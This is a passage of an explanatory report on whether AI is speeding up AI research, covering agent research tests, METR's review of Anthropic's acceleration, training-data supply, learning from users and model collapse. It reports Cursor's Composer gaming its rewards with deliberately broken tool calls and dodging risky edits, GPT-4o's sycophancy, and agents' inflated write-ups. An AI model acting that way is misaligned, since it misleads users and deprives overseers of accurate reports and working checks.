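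Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is near. They also required a paper from each agent, which may have led the agents to write up a negative result when they had nothing better. Even without these problems, papers that scored a 1 or a 2 would probably still have been rejected, especially since the agents' own reviewer rejected them too.

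Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. This agent did better in finding a real dataset to work with, but it made most of the same mistakes. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost nothing for the final experiments and the writing.

### Why the results differ

Whether the agents had a clear score explains much of the difference between these studies. On the weak-to-strong problem, an agent could try a method, measure how much of the gap it closed, and try another. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had no such score. They had to decide whether a failed test meant the idea was wrong or the test was poor, and they usually decided too quickly.

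But a score can't be the whole explanation, because InnovationEval had one too. Its agents started from a strong method and had to match a published advance. On the weak-to-strong problem, the two researchers had only a week and closed less than a quarter of the gap, so the agents had a weaker result to beat. Similarly, systems that rewrite their own scaffolds improve a weak starting point much more easily than a strong one.

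The studies also used different generations of models, and progress since then may have overtaken some of the results.

| Test | Models in the main result | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code optimisation | Claude Opus 4 to Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic repeats the test for each release; the 52-fold result dates from April 2026 |
| Anthropic's next-step choices | Nine Claude models, up to Mythos Preview | Results end in April 2026 |
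| Weak-to-strong supervision | Claude agents, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, on ten different problems |
| Epoch AI's InnovationEval | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but both probably knew the answer |
| Study by Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 on both questions | GPT-5.6 Sol on one question; further runs planned with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 |

The two most negative results therefore come from models that are no longer the best, and no one has cleanly repeated either test on the newest ones. Repeating InnovationEval would require a new invention each time, because models eventually train on the papers that describe earlier inventions. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported in November that five models fell below the target on a new set of 25 machine-learning research challenges, in which agents have 12 hours to design their own experiments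 and measures of success. Models are evidently still weak at open-ended research, though perhaps less so than before.

### The debate over research taste

Researchers call the ability to pick good problems and promising ideas "research taste". Anthropic accepts that people are still better at it but argues that this may matter less than it seems. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and agents do this kind of work well. Anthropic also suggests that taste may be another skill that AI lacks at first and later acquires, like explaining jokes.

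The strongest support for this view comes from TasteVal, where models improved very quickly at designing experiments, which is one part of taste. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models produced new ideas. They had a model sort 540 of the submissions by how much each departed from published work, and none contained a component new to the literature. Neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs.

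The experts invented nothing new either. Of their submissions, 20 percent followed a known recipe, 72 percent combined known parts and 8 percent altered a known part. Combining existing ideas skilfully was evidently the best way to do well on these problems. That supports Anthropic's point about ordinary progress, but it also means that TasteVal can't test whether models are capable of the rarer kind.

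There are some signs that newer models go beyond tuning. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Its account credits Claude Fable with new ideas, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made marginal changes, such as shortening the training schedule. But *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested seven leading models on 36 long tasks and concluded that current agents work more like engineers optimising a system than independent researchers.

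Ideas are also less useful to an agent that can't choose between them. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave seven recent papers on language processing to six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Working alone or as a team of copies, each model proposed five small experiments per paper, predicted their results and ranked them. Separate agents then ran every experiment, and three AI models judged the results.

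Of the 415 proposals, the judges rated 194 as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. On one paper, the four larger models all proposed the same experiment first, whether they worked alone or in teams. The models' top choices were better than a random pick, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better than the first experiment the model had written down. The models' predictions were no more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that hadn't read any of the background code or literature.

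Seven papers are too few to rule out a modest ability to choose well, and AI judges may share the blind spots of the models they assess. Still, the pattern matches that of the agents on the NeurIPS questions, which started with sensible ideas and then discarded them for poor reasons. Judging ideas seems to be a bigger obstacle for current models than producing them.

Researchers can measure how well models predict the results of experiments, which is one part of that judgement. A model that can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90 percent of the gap around October 2030. That progress is steady, but much slower than a doubling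 every three months.

Leading developers don't yet seem to trust agents with the largest choices. Kanke cites a METR risk assessment that found no evidence that any of four frontier companies relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets. Anthropic argues that AI would speed up research even if this never changed, because people could spend nearly all their time choosing directions while agents did the rest. People would then have to trust the agents' results. After reading the inflated write-ups in Epoch AI's test, Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which would use up some of the time saved by delegating.

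## Is AI itself the reason progress is faster?

AI is probably a large part of the reason Anthropic now improves its models faster than it did a year ago. It is much harder to say how large, because Anthropic has withheld most of the relevant evidence. The main source is METR's assessment of the company, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that progress there is about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounts for around 80 percent of the current acceleration. Much of the debate since then has been about the 80 percent estimate.

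### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about fifteen interviews with employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the internal data METR reviewed: benchmark results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

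METR dated each unreleased model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, which put it on the same timeline as the public models. But METR neither requested nor received access to these models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so it had to rely on Anthropic's records.

METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could decline requests for data and redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it did this because rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR could disclose when its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that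 the redactions made them harder to check.

Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement to an unusual degree, and there is some reason to. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that most details about the technology have come from the AI companies themselves, so even a partial outside check is an improvement. METR's team also hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). However, METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the argument.

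### A doubling, give or take a lot

Most of the METR team judged that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong thread, the recent trend on METR's graph is about 29 points a year. That implies about 15 points a year before the change.

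The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choices METR made in the analysis, which matter more. For example, METR had to assume how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. The harder the newest tasks are compared with the older ones, the bigger the advance a model has made by solving them. Other assumptions of this kind give an acceleration from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit the data about equally well.

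If the speed-up were a factor of 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. The public benchmark scores alone therefore can't establish a doubling, and METR's judgement also relied on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their AECI scores suggested, so that part of the later rise is only apparent. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would distort a comparison that includes the rivals' models. The first explanation weakens the case for a doubling, but the second leaves it largely intact. METR's central estimate of two suggests that METR gave the first explanation little weight, or that the redacted evidence outweighed it.

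### What the 80 percent means

METR's 80 percent is a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty, and it applies only to the acceleration as of October 2026. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

It isn't obvious what 80 percent of a doubling is. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, convert it into a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI. This is what one gets by splitting the doubling into two factors that multiply together:

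2^0.8 × 2^0.2 ≈ 1.74 × 1.15 = 2

On this reading, AI alone would have made progress 1.74 times as fast, and all other factors combined would have made it 1.15 times as fast.

METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are redacted, and what remains public is largely employees' statements. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more of them with AI. But two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mention hiring, and one of those two calls it the biggest factor. Another favours an explanation that the report gives only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

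These accounts make it easy to believe that AI speeds up research at Anthropic, but they don't establish by how much. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, staff estimated an average speed-up of about twelvefold from the best internal model. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In METR's spring survey on AI use (METR, 2026), respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. METR saw tentative reasons to think that even these answers were too high.

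The timing also counts slightly against METR's account. The pace picked up in late 2025, when other factors supposedly mattered a lot, and METR's trend line has been straight since then. For AI to explain 80 percent of the acceleration now, the other factors must have faded at about the rate that AI's contribution grew. This is possible, since the effect of a one-off improvement in training methods would fade this way. The trend also may not really be straight. dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently, and the scores are too noisy to rule this out.

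### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' work by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this multiplier, the labour uplift, at roughly 10. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has read only the public version, which Anthropic redacted. The calculation has three steps.

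The first step separates software from hardware. Suppose that effective compute used to double twice a year, once because of more training compute and once because of better software, so that software supplied half of the progress. At twice the pace there are four doublings a year. If training compute grows no faster than before, it still supplies only one of them, so software must supply three and has to improve three times as fast. If software used to supply two thirds of the progress, it made two doublings out of three. It must now make five out of six, which is 2.5 times as fast. In general, if software's earlier share is s and overall progress speeds up by a factor of A, software must speed up by

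m = 1 + (A − 1) / s

The second step goes from software to labour. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so doubling their labour doesn't double the rate of software progress. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs, and assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important:

software progress = √labour × √experiment compute

If experiment compute also stays on its earlier trend, labour must rise by a factor of m². This is a 9-fold increase if software supplied half of the earlier progress, and about 6-fold if it supplied two thirds. Cotra allows for AI causing only part of the doubling and gives a range of 4 to 9.

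The table shows how much the answer depends on these assumptions. The last column uses a slightly different formula, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Software's earlier share of progress | Software speed-up needed | Labour uplift, equal exponents | Labour uplift, Greenblatt's exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
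| 1.3 | Half | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 1.3 | Two thirds | 1.45 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 1.7 | Half | 2.4 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| 1.7 | Two thirds | 2.05 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| 2 | Half | 3 | 9 | 7.4 |
| 2 | Two thirds | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| 3 | Half | 5 | 25 | 18.7 |
| 3 | Two thirds | 4 | 16 | 12.4 |

The labour uplift depends far more on the size of the overall speed-up than on software's share of it. It runs from about 2 to 25 across the range of speed-ups that METR would not find surprising.

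The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that research input (labour and experiment compute together) had to grow 1.5-fold a year to keep software progress steady. If software now improves 2.5 times as fast, the company gets through two and a half years' worth of ideas in a year, so its research input has to grow by 1.5^2.5, or about 2.8-fold. Hiring and chips still supply 1.5-fold growth, so AI must supply the remaining 1.84-fold. Because research input rises only with the square root of labour, the labour uplift has to grow 3.4-fold a year. Over four months, it would have to rise 1.5-fold, from 6.3 to about 9.4.

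This is how Cotra gets from a range of 4 to 9 to a guess of about 10, while warning that a much higher or lower figure is plausible. An uplift of 10 is like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes. Having ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and would often duplicate one another's work.

Cotra finds it striking that the answer is so close to the twelvefold gain in the staff poll, but the match is less striking because both numbers are uncertain. In the spring, Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was giving Anthropic's staff even a fourfold gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded from the eightfold rise in code merged at Anthropic that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output by the second quarter. But Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others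 at METR disagree with the conclusion. If METR's doubling is right, an uplift well above 2 seems likely, and 10 is one of several reasonable guesses.

### More chips for experiments

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that this leaves open whether experiment compute did. Tadepalli had earlier written an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but became less comfortable with them over the following weeks.

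The fuller argument is in Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). If AI lets researchers test ideas K times as fast, a sensible company will give them K times as many chips to test the ideas on. With Greenblatt's exponents, software progress then rises by

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

Labour gets 55 percent of the credit and experiment compute gets 45 percent. Applying this split to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to experiment compute.

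Tadepalli infers this increase in experiment compute from the company's incentives and has not measured it. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that the company spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending could have covered such an increase, but it also includes the cost of serving customers. Steady fourfold annual growth would not by itself make progress speed up, because experiment compute would have had to grow faster than it did before.

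The split also assumes that extra chips cost no more than the first ones. If each doubling of experiment compute made the next chip about 2.5 times as costly, Anthropic would buy fewer chips and AI's share would return to 80 percent, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post. METR did not expect a significant shortage of experiment compute in the coming year. Tadepalli agrees, and thinks this is because Anthropic can scale up its compute.

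Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had enabled researchers to use them, then AI led to the whole gain, and METR's figure could be right. But the gain would still have required the chips, and a company that couldn't get them would gain much less. Extra chips would also lower Cotra's estimate. With equal exponents, if experiment compute rises in step with labour, a threefold software speed-up requires only a threefold labour uplift, instead of a ninefold one.

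### More researchers

Anthropic has been hiring quickly, and dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year. But only growth beyond the earlier trend can explain an acceleration. By Cotra's formula, having twice as many researchers as that trend predicted makes software progress 1.4 times as fast and overall progress 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. This contribution is about the size of the share METR leaves for everything other than AI. To double the pace of progress by hiring alone, Anthropic would have needed six to nine times as many researchers as the trend predicted, all as good as the ones it had.

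### Reinforcement learning arriving late

The rival explanation hardest to dismiss comes from another LessWrong user, nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). The industry's pace of progress roughly doubled during 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Nostalgebraist looked at each developer separately and found that almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same amount, but not until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two.

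Nobody credits coding agents with the change at OpenAI, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic may simply have gotten the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later, which would fit METR's view that non-AI factors were important in late 2025.

METR saw internal measurements of reinforcement learning and the compute it used, so it was well placed to notice such an effect. But its reasons for the 80 percent are redacted, so outsiders can't tell how it dealt with the effect. The pace of progress over time may help show which explanation is right. dprkay estimates that reinforcement learning already takes up so much of training compute that its share may be unable to double again. If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, progress should slow over the next year or so. If AI's help with research is the cause, the pace should hold or increase as the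 models get better.

### One very strong model

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored so much higher than its predecessors that it could make a trend line look steeper on its own. Anthropic said at the time that the gains it could identify in the model came from human research, not AI assistance. Mowshowitz concedes that the results from public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no change in pace before or after it.

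METR answers by pointing to the unreleased models, which continue upward from Mythos faster than the old rate. This makes a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. Anthropic estimated the acceleration at about 1.7 when it published documentation for an earlier Haiku model, and the estimate rose to 1.9 with the addition of more recent internal models.

Progress could have both jumped and sped up. dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that the data fit well if the pace afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change comes ten weeks later. In Cotra's formula, a speed-up of 1.63 requires a labour uplift of about 4 to 5. The graph also has fewer independent data points than it seems to, since two of the unreleased models appear to be versions of public ones from the same date. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late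 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper.

### Tuning to tests, and a share sale

Developers choose training tasks partly with benchmarks in mind, so scores can rise faster than usefulness. This is one reason METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks. Tuning models to benchmarks explains an acceleration only if developers do more of it than before, and one of METR's interpretations of the 1.4 figure is that Anthropic does less of it than other companies. METR also had pretraining measurements, which are harder to raise by practising for particular tests.

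Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment came out, and rapid progress appeals to investors. The company could have shaped what METR saw, because it chose which requests to grant and which evidence to hide. However, its public statements had been more cautious than METR's, and it had a reason to prefer a lower figure, because a doubling would cross a threshold in its safety policy.

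### Anthropic's threshold

The policy is the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic sets out the safety measures it will take as its models become more capable. The version in force since July 2026 contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra summarises its two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
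- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic estimated in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. Benzinga reported that the company had also become less confident in that assessment because models had begun to saturate its most concrete tests.

METR read a private version of the same report, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public and private estimates hardly differ, but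 the public version expressed more confidence that Anthropic was below its threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR had also disagreed with Anthropic over such evidence in May, when it reviewed the company's February report (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's staff survey was too small and too crude to support that claim. It also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

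In its share-sale filing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. On METR's central estimates, the first condition is nearly met if the pace from March 2024 to October 2025 is the right baseline. The second depends on how one reads "due to AI". If AI has to account for the whole doubling, METR's figure for the speed-up from AI, about 1.7, is too low. If AI only has to be the main plausible cause of a doubling, that figure is high enough, unless Tadepalli or nostalgebraist is right about where the acceleration came from.

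## Does material from the internet and users make new models better?

Language models got most of their initial knowledge from internet text, and data from users can improve a product within hours. But the supply of public text grows much more slowly than training datasets, users sometimes reward the wrong behaviour, and AI now writes much of what appears online. So far this feedback loop has probably sped up progress more than it has slowed it, although developers increasingly get their training data in other ways.

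The loop works like this:

1. People publish text, code and video.
2. Crawlers copy the public pages. The best-known archive is Common Crawl, which has scanned the web regularly since 2008.
3. Developers filter the copies, remove duplicates and pretrain a model on the rest.
4. People use the model. Their ratings, corrections and follow-up questions show the developer which answers worked.
5. The developer trains the next version on these signals. Meanwhile, users post some of the model's output online, where the crawlers find it.

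A rating can affect a model the same day. A web page has no effect until a developer pretrains a new model.

### How much public text is there?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the stock of public text in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and updated their figures in 2024. They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they arrived at a central estimate of 510 trillion, with a 95 percent interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion.

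After removing duplicates from this text, developers can train on only 10 to 40 percent of what remains without significantly hurting performance. They can partly make up for the loss by training on the good text several times, which Villalobos and colleagues treat as equivalent to having up to five times as much of it. With both adjustments, Epoch AI estimates the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

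The stock of text grows by between 0 and 10 percent a year, while the largest training datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Those datasets contained around 10 trillion tokens in 2024. At that rate they would reach 24 trillion in 2025, 58 trillion in 2026, 138 trillion in 2027 and 332 trillion in 2028, which is about the whole effective stock. The full forecast also has a median of 2028 for reaching that point, with a range from 2026 to 2032. Doubling the stock would delay it by less than ten months. Private messages and closed social platforms would add about a year and a half, but using them would seriously breach people's privacy.

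This forecast is now more than two years old, and outsiders can't easily check it because some leading developers don't disclose the size of their datasets. Chan and colleagues also warn that internet data will grow too slowly to sustain the current rate of progress past 2028, but they base this on the same estimate, so it isn't independent confirmation. Developers who reached the limit could still use the existing text, but they could no longer improve pretraining by adding more of it. Villalobos and colleagues thought developers would probably get around the limit with synthetic data (text generated by models) and methods that learn more from each token.

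### Paying for practice

Developers have already reduced their reliance on public text by training models on the models' own checked attempts at problems. This requires a supply of problems, and an industry now sells them. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI's newsletter, gathered information from 18 people at AI developers and at the start-ups that supply them.

The suppliers sell environments and tasks. An environment might be a working copy of a spreadsheet program. A task might be to make a table of revenue by region, with a grader that compares the model's table with a reference solution. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each, and exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more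 than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

With these purchases, developers are limited less by a shortage of text than by their budgets and their ability to manage the work. The people interviewed said that finding experts to write tasks is fairly easy, but checking their work is hard. One worried about how to stop contractors from having a language model write the tasks. A bad task wastes both its purchase price and the computing used on it during training, which is an estimated $2,400 per task.

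Purchased tasks can't completely replace web text. Models still start from pretraining, and one founder told Barber and Denain that skill at mathematics tasks, which are easy to produce, doesn't transfer very well to other abilities.

### A new version every five hours

The code editor Cursor is a well-documented case of fast learning from users. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the principle with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

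0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly the same number of suggestions as before, and the main benefit was that they had fewer bad ones to ignore.

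Cursor then applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out larger coding jobs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it. In an A/B test, which compares versions on live users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3 percent.

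These are improvements on real work, but they are small. Each five-hour cycle may contribute only a tiny part of a 2 percent gain, so short cycles don't necessarily mean fast progress. The signals are noisy, so the method needs a lot of data to produce any improvement, which favours companies that already have many users.

Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples with incorrect tool calls, so Composer began to make deliberately broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point, it avoided risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor's staff noticed and corrected both problems.

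### When users reward the wrong thing

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

One cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, which weakened the influence of OpenAI's main reward signal. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.7 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' ratings score them at 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 30 percent of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 0.67 to 0.62. If they make up 50 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65, so training pushes the model toward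 flattery even though the users haven't changed.

OpenAI's offline evaluations and A/B tests had looked good. This is not very surprising, because an A/B test that measures whether people like the answers misses much the same problems as a reward based on whether people like them. Cursor's main measure was harder to satisfy, because a programmer who keeps a piece of code usually has to find out whether it works, while a person who receives bad advice may not find out it was bad for months, if ever.

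In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. According to the Marketing AI Institute, it also pledged to treat sycophancy as a reason to block a release, improve its pre-launch tests and give users more control over the model's behaviour.

Sycophancy remains a problem. In a 2026 study of people asking Claude for personal guidance, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38 percent of conversations about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships. These figures are for another company's model, so they don't show whether OpenAI's changes worked, but they suggest that sycophancy is hardest to remove where nobody can easily check the answer.

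### Model collapse, with ten numbers at a time

A different problem arises when models learn from text that earlier models wrote. In the simplest version, the real data follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with variance σ². The first model is the normal distribution whose mean and variance match those of n numbers drawn from the real data. The second model is fitted in the same way to n numbers drawn from the first, and so on.

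The usual (maximum-likelihood) fit takes the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean is always at least as close to the sample as the true mean is, so the fitted variance comes out slightly too small on average. Each fit repeats the error, and after t fits

expected variance = σ² × (1 − 1/n)^t

The last column of the table gives the results when every model trains on all the earlier data, including the original human sample, plus n new synthetic numbers.

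| Number of fits | New data only, n = 10 | New data only, n = 100 | All data kept, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% of σ² | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 85% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 84% |

With new data only, the variance eventually shrinks to almost nothing, and the model produces practically the same number every time. The mean also drifts, and its expected squared error approaches σ², the same as for a single random draw from the original data. Larger samples slow the collapse but don't prevent it. The standard correction, dividing by n − 1 when estimating the variance, keeps the expected variance at σ², but only because rare chains with a huge variance offset the rest, whose variance still shrinks toward zero.

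Keeping the old data changes the result because each new batch is a smaller part of the total. The kth fit then reduces the expected variance by a fraction of only 1/(nk²). These reductions shrink so quickly that the variance never falls below

σ² × sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

which is about 84 percent of σ² when n is 10, and 98 percent when n is 100.

Experiments with language models followed a similar course. In 2023 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models on their predecessors' output, and the text became increasingly uniform and unrealistic. Many people then worried that AI text would ruin the web as a source of training data. But the harshest version of the experiment replaced the human data at each step, which developers have no reason to do. In 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that performance stops deteriorating when synthetic data accumulate alongside the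 original human data. Villalobos and colleagues also list mixing in human data as one way to limit collapse. They add that repeated training on synthetic data can have diminishing or even negative returns, so avoiding collapse doesn't make synthetic text as good as human text.

The bell-curve example also leaves out selection. When a program can check the answers, developers can discard the wrong ones before training. There is plenty of generated text to select from. By early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year, not far from the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl.

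### How much of the web does AI write?

By the most thorough estimate, around a quarter of web pages now contain AI text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI detectors on more than 5 million Common Crawl pages and corrected for the detectors' errors. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used one of the same detectors on English pages for the Pew Research Center but did not correct for its errors.

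Other studies look only at new material. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published English websites, and The Decoder summarises the results. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the company Graphite, counted new articles. For social media, The Decoder reports figures from Pangram, a company that sells AI detection.

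| Study | Material | Date | Share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, any language | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages published since ChatGPT | July 2026 | Over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
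| Graphite | New articles, mostly AI-written | Early 2025 to early 2026 | About 50% |
| Pangram | LinkedIn posts over 250 words, fully AI-written | April to June 2026 | 41% |
| Pangram | Reddit posts over 250 words, fully AI-written | April to June 2026 | 13% |

The two estimates for English pages, 10 and 33 percent, are far apart, probably in part because the studies measure AI writing differently. Bestvater and colleagues count only pages with significant signs of AI authorship, while Visokay and colleagues also adjust for AI text that the detectors miss. Pangram's sample also isn't random. According to PPC Land, it comes from people who installed the company's browser extension and agreed to share their data.

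AI detectors also flag some human writing by mistake. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) found that a detector classified 23 percent of recent LinkedIn posts as AI-generated, along with 6.6 percent of posts from before ChatGPT. If its false-alarm rate has not changed, at least 18 percent of the recent posts were AI-generated.

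Visokay and colleagues found that the share of pages with AI text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then, but Graphite found that AI's share of new articles had stopped growing. Both findings can be right, because the share across the whole web keeps rising as long as new pages contain more AI text than old ones. People also have a reason to keep using AI. Wu and colleagues found that LinkedIn posts with more signs of AI writing received more reactions and comments than the same author's other posts, mostly because they were longer and contained fewer links. This is a correlation, and authors may use AI more on the posts they care about most.

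### What this does to new models

No study has yet measured how much the AI text already on the web has helped or harmed a leading model. The closest evidence is about the text itself. Dolezal and colleagues tested six common fears about AI writing online and found support for two, that it covers a narrower range of meaning and that it is more positive in tone. The first is worrying because model collapse also begins with a loss of variety. But less variety on the web doesn't automatically reduce the variety of a model's output, since developers choose what to train on.

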